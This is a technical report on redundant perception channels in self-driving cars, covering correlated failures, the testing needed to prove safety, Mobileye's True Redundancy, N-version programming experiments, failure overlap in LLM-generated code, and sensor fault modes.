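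Building the channels differently does not by itself meet the requirement, because two difficulty functions can differ in many places and still be high in the same scenes. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023), which applies the model to image classifiers, goes too far in stating that methods with different difficulty functions will have negatively correlated failures. They can, but they need not. Littlewood and colleagues expect the correlation between methods to be positive in practice, and see no current way to justify a negative one for a real system. They still expect forced diversity to give a more reliable pair than Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts, provided that the individual channels are just as good.

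They also doubt that different sensors guarantee independence. Sensors that work on different physical principles are less likely to break down or lose their signal together, but the software that interprets their signals may still share design faults. In learned perception, these faults include gaps in the training data. Suppose one team trains a network on camera images and another trains one on laser measurements. If neither team has collected many examples of people in wheelchairs, both networks may be poor at detecting them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that diversity among language models should be defined by the failure it is supposed to prevent, and the same principle applies to perception systems.

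Independence is not valuable in itself, either. A lidar channel that missed 2 per cent of pedestrians in every kind of scene would have constant difficulty, so its failures would be independent of the camera's. Paired with the camera channel in the example, it would leave about 2.2 pedestrians per million undetected, twice as many as two camera networks from the same process. Developers therefore have to weigh the quality of a second channel against its difference from the first, but Littlewood and colleagues note that the quantitative knowledge this requires is usually missing.

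Both models describe averages over everything that a process might produce, whereas a car carries one particular pair of networks. Littlewood and colleagues therefore argue that diversity can have a benefit that the averages hide. In their example, which uses invented figures, a process produces programs that fail on average once in 1,000 demands, but it sometimes produces a bad one, so developers can be 99 per cent confident only of a rate below one in 100. A diverse pair might fail on average once in 2,000 demands, which is only a twofold improvement, while the rate that developers can claim with 99 per cent confidence improves tenfold, to one in 1,000. This would happen if all the programs shared a few faults but the extra faults of the bad ones affected different demands. The example shows how a second perception system could improve assurance more than it improves average reliability,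 by protecting developers against an unusually poor first one.

### Correlation and the size of a test

For a particular pair of channels, engineers can express the tendency to fail together as a correlation coefficient, ρ. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if two equally reliable channels always fail together. Let each channel fail with probability *p*. The covariance of the two failures is P(both fail) − *p*², and dividing it by the variance of a single channel's failures, *p*(1 − *p*), gives ρ. Rearranged, and with 1 − *p* taken as 1 because *p* is tiny, this becomes the formula that Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, use:

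P(both fail) ≈ ρ*p* + *p*²

If one channel has failed, the other fails too with probability of about ρ + *p*. For two channels that each fail once in 10,000 demands, a correlation of 0.01 means that they share about one failure in 100. They therefore fail together about once in a million demands (ρ*p*), whereas multiplying their failure probabilities as if they were independent gives one in 100 million (*p*²). That product is a good approximation only when ρ is much smaller than *p*. In the first example of easy and hard scenes, the correlation was just 0.009.

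The correlation also determines how much testing a safety claim needs. If a system fails with probability *p* per demand, the chance that it gets through *N* demands without failing is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or approximately e^(−*Np*). This falls to 5 per cent when *N* is about 3/*p*. Developers who see no failures in 3,000 representative demands can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. For 99 per cent confidence they need about 4,600 demands, or 46,000 if the rate must be below one in 10,000. Engineers completed a test of that size on the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

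Driving requires much lower failure rates. Gottschalk and colleagues start from German traffic in 2019, with 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres, or one per 250 million kilometres. Their most optimistic case assumes that one labelled camera frame for every ten metres is enough, that the car has to be only ten times safer than human drivers, that perception may cause half of the remaining deaths, and that the test vehicles have no fatal failures. The permitted rate is then one fatal perception failure per 5 billion kilometres. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 15 billion kilometres of driving, or 1.5 trillion frames. The labelling alone would cost about 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's gross domestic product that year. Under their most pessimistic assumptions, the test needs 23,000 trillion frames.

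Two independent channels would greatly reduce the testing required, because each channel's failure rate could be as high as the square root of the permitted rate. The calculation below treats each kilometre of driving as one demand, and sets a slightly stricter confidence level for each channel so that both claims hold jointly at the required confidence.

| What the developers test, in the best case | Permitted failures of each system or channel | Frames needed |
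|---|---|---|
| The whole system, directly | 1 in 5 billion km | 1.5 trillion |
| Two channels, independent | 1 in 71,000 km | 52.2 million |
| Two channels, correlation 0.01 | 1 in 50 million km | 36.9 billion |

Two independent channels make the test almost 29,000 times smaller than direct testing, but a correlation of 0.01 between them makes it only about 40 times smaller. Gottschalk and colleagues consider even this smaller test hardly feasible. Adding a third channel reduces the test to 1.54 million frames if all three are independent, but with correlations of 0.01 it again requires about 5 billion. Even 0.01 is optimistic, since the correlations that Gottschalk and colleagues measured between small networks in the laboratory were at least ten times higher.

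### Why a low correlation is expensive to prove

To keep the smaller test and get the full benefit of two channels, developers would have to measure the correlation ρ and show that it is no larger than *p*, which is 0.000014 in the best case above. Showing only that ρ is close to zero would not be enough.

Gottschalk and colleagues work out how much data that would take. Suppose the true correlation is exactly zero. An estimate from *N* demands then scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*N*, and for 95 per cent confidence the developers need 1.645/√*N* to be smaller than the bound they want to prove. That bound is *p*, the square root of the rate permitted for the whole system. Squaring both sides gives:

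*N* ≥ 2.7 / (permitted system rate)

Testing the whole system directly requires a distance of 3.0 divided by the same rate. The square root that made the test small cancels out, so the developers again need about 13.5 billion kilometres of testing.

Correlation between the channels' failures shows up in test data in the demands on which both fail. In the best case, two independent channels fail together once in 5 billion kilometres, and if ρ equals *p* they fail together twice over the same distance. Telling these two possibilities apart requires driving several times that distance, and a fleet that has driven so far has already tested the whole system directly. The recordings must also come from both channels in the same scenes, because two separate datasets, however large, contain no information about coincident failures.

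A weaker bound requires less data. To be 95 per cent confident that the second channel shares no more than one in 100 of the first channel's failures, developers need about 300 failures of the first, none of which the second shares. They could reduce the burden by searching recordings for likely failures instead of labelling every frame, or by using synthetic test data, both of which Gottschalk and colleagues mention. Both require evidence that the selected or simulated scenes represent the hard scenes on real roads. Developers could also make one channel so simple that it is possibly perfect, meaning that they can argue for a high probability that it has no faults, but this suits a conventional checker better than a learned perception system.

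Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that redundancy could moderately reduce the amount of test data needed and work alongside other methods. Their calculations concern what anyone can demonstrate about safety in advance, not whether self-driving cars are unsafe, and they believe such cars could eventually drive better than people. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that testing alone is insufficient for anything beyond everyday risks, and these figures show that adding a second learned channel does not by itself change that.

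### Mobileye's True Redundancy

The best-known commercial use of the square-root argument comes from Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes a car with two channels, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Each channel has to detect everything that matters and build a full model of the surroundings, whereas many self-driving cars merge the data from all their sensors into a single model. Mobileye has built development cars that drive on each channel alone. The combined car relies mainly on the camera channel, and the radar-lidar channel adds safety.

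Mobileye presents this as a solution to the testing problem. It estimates that a car that merges its sensor data early would need hundreds of millions of hours of validation data for each software update, while its own channels need only tens of thousands. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) gave a smaller difference, between tens of thousands of hours and millions.

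A press article that MacSurfer carried gives the arithmetic behind the claim. If each channel makes a critical error less than once in 30,000 hours, both should do so at once no more than once in 30,000 × 30,000 hours, which is 900 million, or roughly a billion. By the same arithmetic, a target of 900 million hours between critical errors for the car becomes a target of 30,000 hours for each channel. This assumes that the channels fail independently, which is far from clear, according to the article.

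Two smaller corrections apply even if the channels fail independently. First, running a channel for 30,000 hours without error does not show that its error rate is below one in 30,000 hours. By the rule above, that takes about 90,000 error-free hours for 95 per cent confidence, and about 138,000 for 99 per cent. Second, multiplying the two hourly error rates treats errors as coincident if they fall within the same hour. This is cautious for errors that last a second, since two of those would seldom overlap. But if each error came from a fault that persisted for a day, such as a misaligned sensor, two independent channels would be at fault together about once in 19 million hours.

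The assumption of independence matters far more. If both channels process the same 90,000 hours of driving without a critical error, the developers can claim only that coincident errors occur less than once in 30,000 hours. The remaining factor of 30,000 comes entirely from that assumption.

Mobileye gives several reasons to expect independence. In its safety methodology, the company argues that dividing perception by sensor type makes the channels more independent, in the sense that the probability of missing an object is the product of the two channels' probabilities of missing it. Within each channel, Mobileye also uses different algorithms for critical functions, such as detecting vehicles both by their appearance and by triangulation between cameras. Mobileye's *When It Comes to AV Safety Experience Counts* adds that redundancy must rest on independent sources of information, which is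 why the company builds two complete systems. Separate test fleets, one without cameras and one with only cameras, ensure that neither channel relies on the other during development. Amnon Shashua, the chief executive, compares the arrangement to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same time.

These are good reasons to expect a lower correlation than between two camera networks, but they do not show that it is close to zero. Multiplying the failure probabilities requires a stronger claim than "increases independence". Shashua does not mention that both phones can lose their signal in the same tunnel, even though their software may crash for unrelated reasons. Two perception channels likewise share every scene, and Eckhardt and Lee's model shows that this can be enough to make failures coincide, even if the channels have nothing else in common.

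Road demonstrations cannot establish how correlated the two channels' failures are. *Can Mobileye Validate 'True Redundancy'?* (Yoshida, 2018) describes a press event in Jerusalem where the car had twelve cameras and no other sensors, so there was no second channel to test. Mobileye later released an unedited video of a car with both channels driving through the city at night. The video shows the combined system working, but one successful drive would be expected at any plausible correlation. Mobileye's current description of True Redundancy gives no figures for how often both channels have failed together.

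The formula shows how much the result depends on that missing figure. In the table, each channel's error rate is one error in 30,000 hours, as in the press article, and only the correlation varies.

| Correlation | Share of one channel's errors that the other shares | Average time between coincident errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 30,000 | 900 million hours |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 7,500 | 225 million hours |
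| 0.001 | 1 in 970 | 29 million hours |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 3 million hours |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 300,000 hours |

At a correlation of 0.01, coincident errors are 300 times more frequent than Mobileye's reasoning implies. To restore the target of 900 million hours, each channel could make no more than one critical error in nine million hours, and showing this would take about 27 million hours without error. At a correlation of 0.001, each channel would need about 2.7 million error-free hours. A direct test of the whole car would require 2.7 billion hours, so the two-channel design could greatly reduce the testing needed even if the channels are slightly correlated, though not to tens of thousands of hours.

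Establishing that the correlation is as low as 0.01 would take 300 unshared errors, which would accumulate over about nine million hours of driving in cars that carry both channels. Mobileye can test individual functions, such as pedestrian detection, on billions of miles of data from customers' driver-assistance systems, but data from cars with only cameras cannot show what a radar-lidar channel would have missed.

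The design has an advantage here over one that merges sensor data early. Because each channel builds a full model, Mobileye can run both in the same car, record every disagreement, and check how often an error in one is matched by an error in the other. The calculation behind the safety claim also depends on the car acting correctly whenever at least one channel is right. Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback design addresses what the car should do when the channels disagree.

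Mobileye expects to save the most on software updates, but the claim is also most vulnerable there, because a retrained camera network may share more of the radar-lidar channel's failures. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off: debugging makes each program more reliable but may leave the programs less diverse. If an update cut the camera channel's errors from one in 30,000 hours to one in 60,000 but raised the share that coincide with radar-lidar errors from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the two channels would fail together five times as often. Testing the camera channel alone would show only the improvement.

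## Laboratory experiments: do independently built programs and networks fail together?

A second perception channel adds less when it shares more of the first one's failures. We cannot derive the number of shared failures from theory, but we can measure it in experiments on systems that fail often enough to produce data. The earliest experiments used ordinary programs written under N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same requirements, the machine runs all the versions, and a vote decides the output. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) explains that designers can either let the teams work separately and hope that their programs differ, or deliberately try to use different algorithms.

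The idea of redundancy came from hardware, where a spare part is a good defence against wear. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a report on a NASA experiment, cautions that the same conclusion does not immediately follow for software, which fails because of design faults rather than wear.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The best-known test of whether independently written programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Engineers were already relying on multi-version programming. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 ran two programs and disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed.

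Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to examine up to 100 radar echoes, check fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have removed common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

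Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when the individual failure rates imply about 127 if failures had been independent. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, when fewer than one would be expected under independence. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with more than 99 per cent confidence.

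They also published the number of shared failures for all 162 pairs of one Virginia program and one Irvine program. On average, both programs in a pair failed on 11 tests in a million, about 30 times as many as expected if they failed independently. A single program in these pairs failed on an average of about 635 in a million. A second program would therefore have reduced failures almost sixtyfold if the system could have used the right answer whenever either program produced it.

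The pairs varied widely around this average. Of the 90 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 54 never failed together. At the other extreme, one Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed all of them too. Developers who happened to choose that pair would have gained nothing over using the Virginia program alone.

Inspecting the code for common mistakes would also not have reliably predicted which programs would fail together. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For instance, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times. Conversely, many coincident failures came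 from faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the programs. These faults were connected by what the programs had to compute for that particular input, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's account of hard inputs.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before anyone ran the programs. They also thought the problem was too small for real diversity, since its specification filled six pages and one student had solved it in 327 lines. Knight and Leveson answered these points in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the critics at length.

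Knight and Leveson had better evidence than their critics on the quality of the programs. Their programs failed far less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. The later UCLA study that the critics cited as a contrary result counted identical faults, and the cosine mistake shows why that is a poor substitute for counting coincident failures. According to Knight and Leveson, none of the study's published papers tested independence.

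The argument about size is more evenly balanced. Large systems have many faults where their components connect, and Knight and Leveson acknowledged that a small program could not reveal these. But a longer specification can reduce diversity. The specification in the later UCLA study was 64 pages long and prescribed some algorithms exactly, so the programmers had fewer decisions to make differently.

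Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that a voting system gives a wrong result only if its programs make similar errors, since it can detect answers that differ. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has also failed if it produces no answer when one is needed. Which view is right depends on whether the machine can stop safely, as the Swedish railway could by turning its signals red. Even a machine that can stop safely is not protected if two channels both miss a pedestrian, because both report an empty road and comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error.

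The NASA experiment is the most important evidence in the dispute, because it used a development method closely related to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. Teams at four universities wrote 20 programs, which the researchers ran on 921,000 simulated inputs. Knight and Leveson report that the results also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. In 2005, Michael Lyu, another of the original critics, and his coauthors Cai and Vouk still called the correlation of faults a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

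Knight and Leveson claimed less than their critics suggested, and did not conclude that N-version programming was useless. They concluded that the programs did not fail independently on the problem they had studied, that this result might or might not extend to other problems, and that nobody should use N-version programming in crucial systems because they assume independence.

### Does a second version help more as programs improve?

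If failures were independent, diversity would help reliable programs most. A majority vote among three programs that each fail with probability *p* would fail with probability about 3*p*², so it would reduce failures by a factor of about 1/(3*p*). That factor is about 3 for programs that fail once in ten demands and over 3,000 for programs that fail once in 10,000.

The reply to the critics gives failure rates for three experiments, which allow a rough check. The table's column for independent failures is calculated as if all the programs in an experiment were equally reliable.

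| Experiment | One program fails | A vote among three fails | The vote would fail if failures were independent | Actual rate compared with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly, 18 programs | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 1.1 times |
| NASA, 20 programs | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 2 times |
| Knight and Leveson, 27 programs | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | 0.0000015 | 27 times |

Voting reduced failures about 30-fold in the NASA experiment. Knight and Leveson's programs were almost nine times as reliable as NASA's, so voting would have reduced their failures about 480-fold if the programs had failed independently. It reduced them only about 18-fold. The vote fell further short of what independence implies in the experiment with the more reliable programs.

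Three experiments on different problems cannot establish a trend. The published rates are rounded, and Kelly may have chosen especially difficult inputs. A proper test needs many programs of varying reliability, all written for the same problem.

Programming contests provide many independently written programs for the same problem. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Van der Meulen, 2008) drew on more than 2.5 million programs, covering over 1,500 problems, that people around the world had submitted to the Online Judge, a contest website that checks each entry automatically. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (Van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) analysed 36,123 programs for a single problem, using the theories of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller. With that many programs, researchers can estimate the difficulty function by counting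 how many fail on each input.

The gain will probably level off because some of a program's failures also occur in its partner. If one in 20 does, the pair can be at most 20 times as reliable as that program, however good the two become. The gain keeps growing only if the shared proportion shrinks along with the failure rate. Debugging may instead increase that proportion. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch faults peculiar to one program more readily than faults that come from a difficulty in the problem itself.

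Diversity can be worth paying for even when the gain is limited. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2005) warn that separate teams may make similar mistakes, but they consider the case for diversity strong because the possible gain appears to be higher than developers can achieve by trying to write one very reliable program. A perception team would be choosing between adding a second channel and spending the same money on improving the first. *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'* describes it as an open question whether deliberate differences between the versions reduce shared failures enough to matter.

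### Programs written by language models

Language models make it easy to produce many versions of a program, so researchers can now vary how the versions are produced and measure how that affects whether they fail together. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave 224 contest problems to twelve models. For each problem, each model made five attempts at every combination of five programming languages and three prompt styles, for a total of about 200,000 programs. They discarded programs that failed a few basic tests, much as a real project would, and ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about twenty edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

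Two programs that fail many tests will share some failures by chance. If one fails three of ten tests and the other fails four, they will share an average of 3 × 4/10, or 1.2, failures by chance. About 66 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain on the ordinary tests, and 72 per cent did on the edge cases.

To find out what the overlap costs, Nogueira and colleagues introduced a measure called redundancy effectiveness. It is the fraction of the improvement available under independence that a majority vote achieves in practice:

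redundancy effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of one program) / (reliability of the vote if failures were independent − average reliability of one program)

A program counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. Suppose three programs solve an average of 80 out of 100 problems each, and their vote would solve 90 if their failures were independent. If the vote actually solves 84, it has gained four problems out of a possible ten, so its effectiveness is 0.4. An effectiveness of 1 means voting works as well as it would if failures were independent, and a negative value means it does worse than the average single program.

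In the experiment, voting raised reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The next table gives the effectiveness for different ways of choosing the programs.

| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| From the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| In the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
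| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| From the same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model had the largest effect, while changing the prompt had almost no effect. This result is relevant to perception because developers often adapt a network that someone else has already trained on a very large dataset. Two channels adapted from the same network are more like two programs written by the same model than two written by different models. But this is an analogy between writing code and recognising pedestrians, so it doesn't justify applying the figure of 0.27 to perception.

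Some combinations of models did much better than the average. Votes combining programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two models whose failures overlapped least, reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which had a reliability of 0.98 alone. The most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. A vote includes the outputs of weaker programs, so a partner that fails on different inputs can still lower reliability if it fails more often.

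The researchers also examined about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. Programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault. On one problem, which asked whether values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them relied on totals such as the size of the grid and ignored its layout. Engineers who looked only at the test results would have overestimated the programs' diversity, and an input whose correct answer depended more on layout could have made most of them fail at once.

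The measure's calculation for independent failures treats all the tests for a problem as equally hard, so part of the shortfall may reflect hard tests that defeat good programs of any kind, rather than a common fault. The distinction hardly matters for a safety claim, because the systems fail together either way. It does matter to engineers trying to fix the shortfall, because using a different model may correct a shared misconception but cannot make a hard input easy.

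### Small image classifiers

Gottschalk and colleagues ran comparable experiments on neural networks that classify images. Their main tests used handwritten letters and small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and machines. They trained networks in pairs and varied the training images, the architecture, and the method of setting the starting weights. Each network classified the same test images, and the researchers calculated the correlation between the two networks' errors in each pair.

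The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. The table below shows four of the eight combinations. The columns for both networks being wrong can be calculated from the correlation and the average accuracy, if the two networks in a pair are equally accurate.

| What differs within the pair | Letters: correlation | Letters: accuracy | Letters: both wrong | Photographs: correlation | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: both wrong |
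|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22% |
| Architecture and starting weights | 0.71 | 91.1% | 6.5% | 0.74 | 72.1% | 23% |
| Training images | 0.58 | 89.7% | 6.5% | 0.66 | 66.1% | 26% |
| All three | 0.58 | 89.6% | 6.5% | 0.65 | 66.3% | 26% |

Only separate training images lowered the correlation noticeably. The two architectures differed by a single layer, so the results do not show that networks of fundamentally different designs would fail together as often as these did.

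Training the networks on separate images also lowered their average accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points on the letters and 6 points on the photographs. As a result, the less correlated pairs were no safer. Both networks were wrong at once on about the same share of letters as before, and on a larger share of photographs. Developers who chose the pair with the lowest correlation would have made the wrong choice for the photographs. The drop in accuracy is puzzling, since Gottschalk and colleagues state that they gave every network only half of the training images to keep the comparison fair.

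When correlations are this high, a second network can help only a little. A letter network trained on separate images from its partner was wrong on about one image in ten overall, but on about six in ten of the images its partner got wrong.

The researchers then sorted the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. In the most uncertain group, the correlations fell to between 0.23 and 0.45. In the most confident group they were practically 1, so when one network was confidently wrong, the other was too. Errors are rare in that group, and a few may be mislabelled images that any good network would be marked wrong on. The pattern is still worrying for safety, because the second network helped most when the first was already unsure, and hardly at all with confident mistakes.

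### Training networks to fail differently

Since independence did not arise by itself, Gottschalk and colleagues tried to create it by training two letter-recognition networks together and adding a penalty whenever one gave a high probability to the other's wrong answer. A mild penalty reduced the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the networks' pooled answer by almost one percentage point, from 93.5 per cent. Stronger penalties did more harm than good. When the correlation fell below 0.3, the average accuracy of the individual networks had dropped from over 91 per cent to roughly 72 per cent.

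Five networks gave a similar result. If five letter networks as accurate as those in this experiment failed independently, all five would be wrong on about one image in 400,000. In fact they were all wrong on about one in 25. A moderate penalty reduced this to one in 33. A penalty ten times as strong lowered the average correlation further, from 0.53 to 0.43, but all five were then wrong on one image in 14, and the worst network was right only 39 per cent of the time. Another training method produced negative correlations, which in theory are better than independence, but it improved the group's results even less.

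A network can fail differently from its partner by getting some images right that its partner gets wrong, or by getting some wrong that its partner gets right. Both lower the correlation between their failures, but only the first reduces the number of images that both get wrong. A training penalty on this correlation does not guarantee the first kind of difference, so developers should judge such methods by how often all the channels fail together.

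### Simulated sensors

The letter networks all received the same images, but a car's channels usually receive different data. To imitate different sensors, the researchers took digits stored as three-dimensional point clouds, rotated them by five fixed angles, and flattened each rotated version into a two-dimensional picture. They trained one network for each angle.

Different views reduced the correlation much more than separate training images had. Without any penalty, the average correlation between the five networks was about 0.24. Individually, the networks were only 70 to 82 per cent accurate, much less than the letter networks, although digits are normally easier to classify. Yet at least one of the five was right on 97 per cent of the images, compared with 96 per cent for the five letter networks, so adding networks helped considerably when each had its own view.

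Even so, the networks were far from independent. Five independent networks with an average accuracy of 75 per cent would all be wrong on about one image in 1,000, but these were all wrong on about 30. Training them to fail differently did not improve results further. The strongest penalty lowered the correlation to 0.15 but also reduced the share of images that at least one network got right to 88 per cent.

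That share is also optimistic, because a system cannot identify which of its five networks is right. When the researchers pooled the five answers into one, accuracy was 89 per cent. Gottschalk and colleagues add that acting on a warning from any one network could cause too many false alarms for practical pedestrian detection.

The five views only roughly imitate a car's sensors. Each is a picture of the same cloud of points, whereas cameras, lidar and radar measure different physical properties. Glare can blind a camera without affecting a laser scanner, and the experiment had no equivalent. But the digits also contained no fog, dirt or obstruction that could degrade all five views at once. Gottschalk and colleagues accept that their findings do not transfer directly to physically different sensors.

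### From frequent errors to rare ones

Experiments with students' programs, generated code and image classifiers have each produced a clear counterexample to the general claim that separately built systems fail independently. Developers who multiply the failure rates of two channels therefore need evidence that those channels fail independently in their own system.

We cannot determine from these experiments which correlation to use instead. The image classifiers misclassified 9 to 34 per cent of the test images, while a perception channel in a car might have to miss no more than one pedestrian in 10,000. The correlation may change as failures become rarer. It averaged only about 0.02 among the pairs of programs from Virginia and Irvine, which failed far less often than the classifiers. The following table shows what various measured correlations would mean for two channels that each fail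 once in 10,000 demands.

| Assumed correlation | Where it comes from | Both channels fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independence | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.02 | Average pair of programs, Knight and Leveson | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.24 | Simulated sensors, Gottschalk and colleagues | 1 in 42,000 |
| 0.58 | Letter networks with separate training images | 1 in 17,000 |

At each of the three measured correlations, the two channels fail together at least 200 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Adding the second channel would make missed pedestrians 50 times rarer at the lowest correlation, 0.02, but would reduce them by less than half at the highest, 0.58. The number of missed pedestrians therefore differs almost thirtyfold between these two values, and the experiments give no reason to prefer one of them for a car.

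It is equally uncertain whether failures overlap more as systems improve. Among the language models, the stronger ones' failures overlapped less with those of other models. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had about a third as much excess overlap, by the study's measure, as the most similar pair of weak models. This is probably because strong models avoid simple errors that many weak ones share. In the problems the researchers inspected, for instance, 254 programs contained the same mistake, which made them too slow for large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of these programs, and the strongest models wrote none. However, programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together, especially on edge cases.

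So the overlap between two perception channels' failures could shrink as the channels improve, if better training removes errors that both used to make, or grow, if the remaining failures are concentrated in scenes that are hard for any sensor or network. The study of generated code does not show which would happen in vision. It tested models that were not the largest available, on short problems with a single right answer, and the classifiers of 2021 were tiny by current standards. Two channels that start from the same pretrained network are more worrying, because failures closely followed the choice of model.

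Direct measurement would show how often a particular car's channels fail together, but it is much harder for perception than for programs. Suppose the first channel misses one pedestrian in 10,000. Bounding the proportion of its failures that the second channel shares at one in 100 takes 300 failures, and collecting them takes recordings of about three million encounters, with a reliable record of who was there. Knight and Leveson completed their million tests in five months on fifteen computers because a reference program could check every answer, but no such program exists for street scenes.

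## Sensor studies: do cameras, lidar and radar fail for different reasons?

For street scenes, human annotators can replace a reference program by marking the objects in a recorded drive. Researchers can then run a camera network and a lidar network on the recording and count the objects that both missed. Using different sensors can reduce that number, but how much depends on their physical weaknesses and on what can make several of them fail at once.

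### What each sensor measures

A camera records light from the sun, street lamps or headlights reflected by objects. Its images have high resolution and show colour and texture, which makes them the best data for telling a pedestrian from a post. In darkness there is too little light to record, and glare from a low sun can wash out part of the image. A camera doesn't measure distance, so software must estimate it from the geometry of the scene. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that distance and apparent size influenced camera-based detectors more than lidar-based ones.

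Lidar emits its own laser light, so it works in the dark. The most common design measures distance by timing the echoes of laser pulses. A pulse takes 200 billionths of a second to travel to a pedestrian 30 metres away and back. This gives an accurate position, but a surface that absorbs laser light returns little or nothing. Fog, rain and snow weaken the pulses, produce false echoes and leave fewer measured points on real objects, according to *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026). Points also become sparser with distance, so a small object far away may return only a handful.

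Radar uses radio waves about 4 millimetres long, which fog droplets barely disturb because they are hundreds of times smaller. Radar also measures speed directly, but its picture is coarse. A radar that can only separate directions two degrees apart cannot distinguish objects 30 metres away that are less than about a metre apart. A parked van's stronger echo may therefore hide a pedestrian beside it. Waves that bounce off several surfaces also create clutter and ghost objects.

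*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews the faults of cameras, lidar and radar, and the table below draws mainly on it.

| Cause | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness or glare | Loses detail | Little effect | Little effect |
| Surface that absorbs laser light | Little effect in daylight | Few or no echoes | Usually little effect |
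| Surroundings that reflect radio waves | No effect | No effect | Clutter and ghost objects |
| Fog | Loses contrast | Shorter range, false echoes | Little effect |
| Heavy rain or snow | Drops on the lens, poor contrast | Fewer points, false echoes | Small effect unless water or snow covers the sensor |
| Mud or ice on the sensor | Blocks the view | Blocks the pulses | Weakens the signal |
| Obstruction such as a van | Hides the pedestrian | Hides the pedestrian | Usually hides the pedestrian |
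| Faulty alignment or timing | Misplaces the pedestrian | Misplaces the pedestrian | Misplaces the pedestrian |

### Causes that affect several sensors

The first three rows support dividing perception by sensor type, as Mobileye does. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) supports the same division, arguing that a car that can also drive on radar and lidar alone could carry on safely if, for example, mud got on its front camera. But a lorry that throws mud onto the camera may well throw it onto the lidar window and the radar cover too, much as ice can block several of an aircraft's airspeed sensors at once.

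Alignment and timing faults are less visible. Vibration and heat can shift a sensor's position, and temperature changes can upset the calibration of both lidar and radar. A sensor that has turned by one degree misplaces a pedestrian 30 metres away by half a metre. A clock error of a tenth of a second misplaces the pedestrian by 1.4 metres if the car is travelling at 14 metres per second. Software that merges the channels may then fail to match two reports of the same person. Intense laser light, such as a lidar's, can also permanently destroy camera pixels.

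Channels can also fail together because of shared maps, labels or gaps in training data, rather than physics. If both channels rely on a map that omits a new crossing, both may give too little weight to signs that someone is about to cross. If annotators have left people on electric scooters unlabelled, the camera and lidar networks trained on those labels will both learn to ignore them. An object absent from every training set, such as a person in a carnival costume, may also confuse both networks, even though each sensor has recorded it perfectly.

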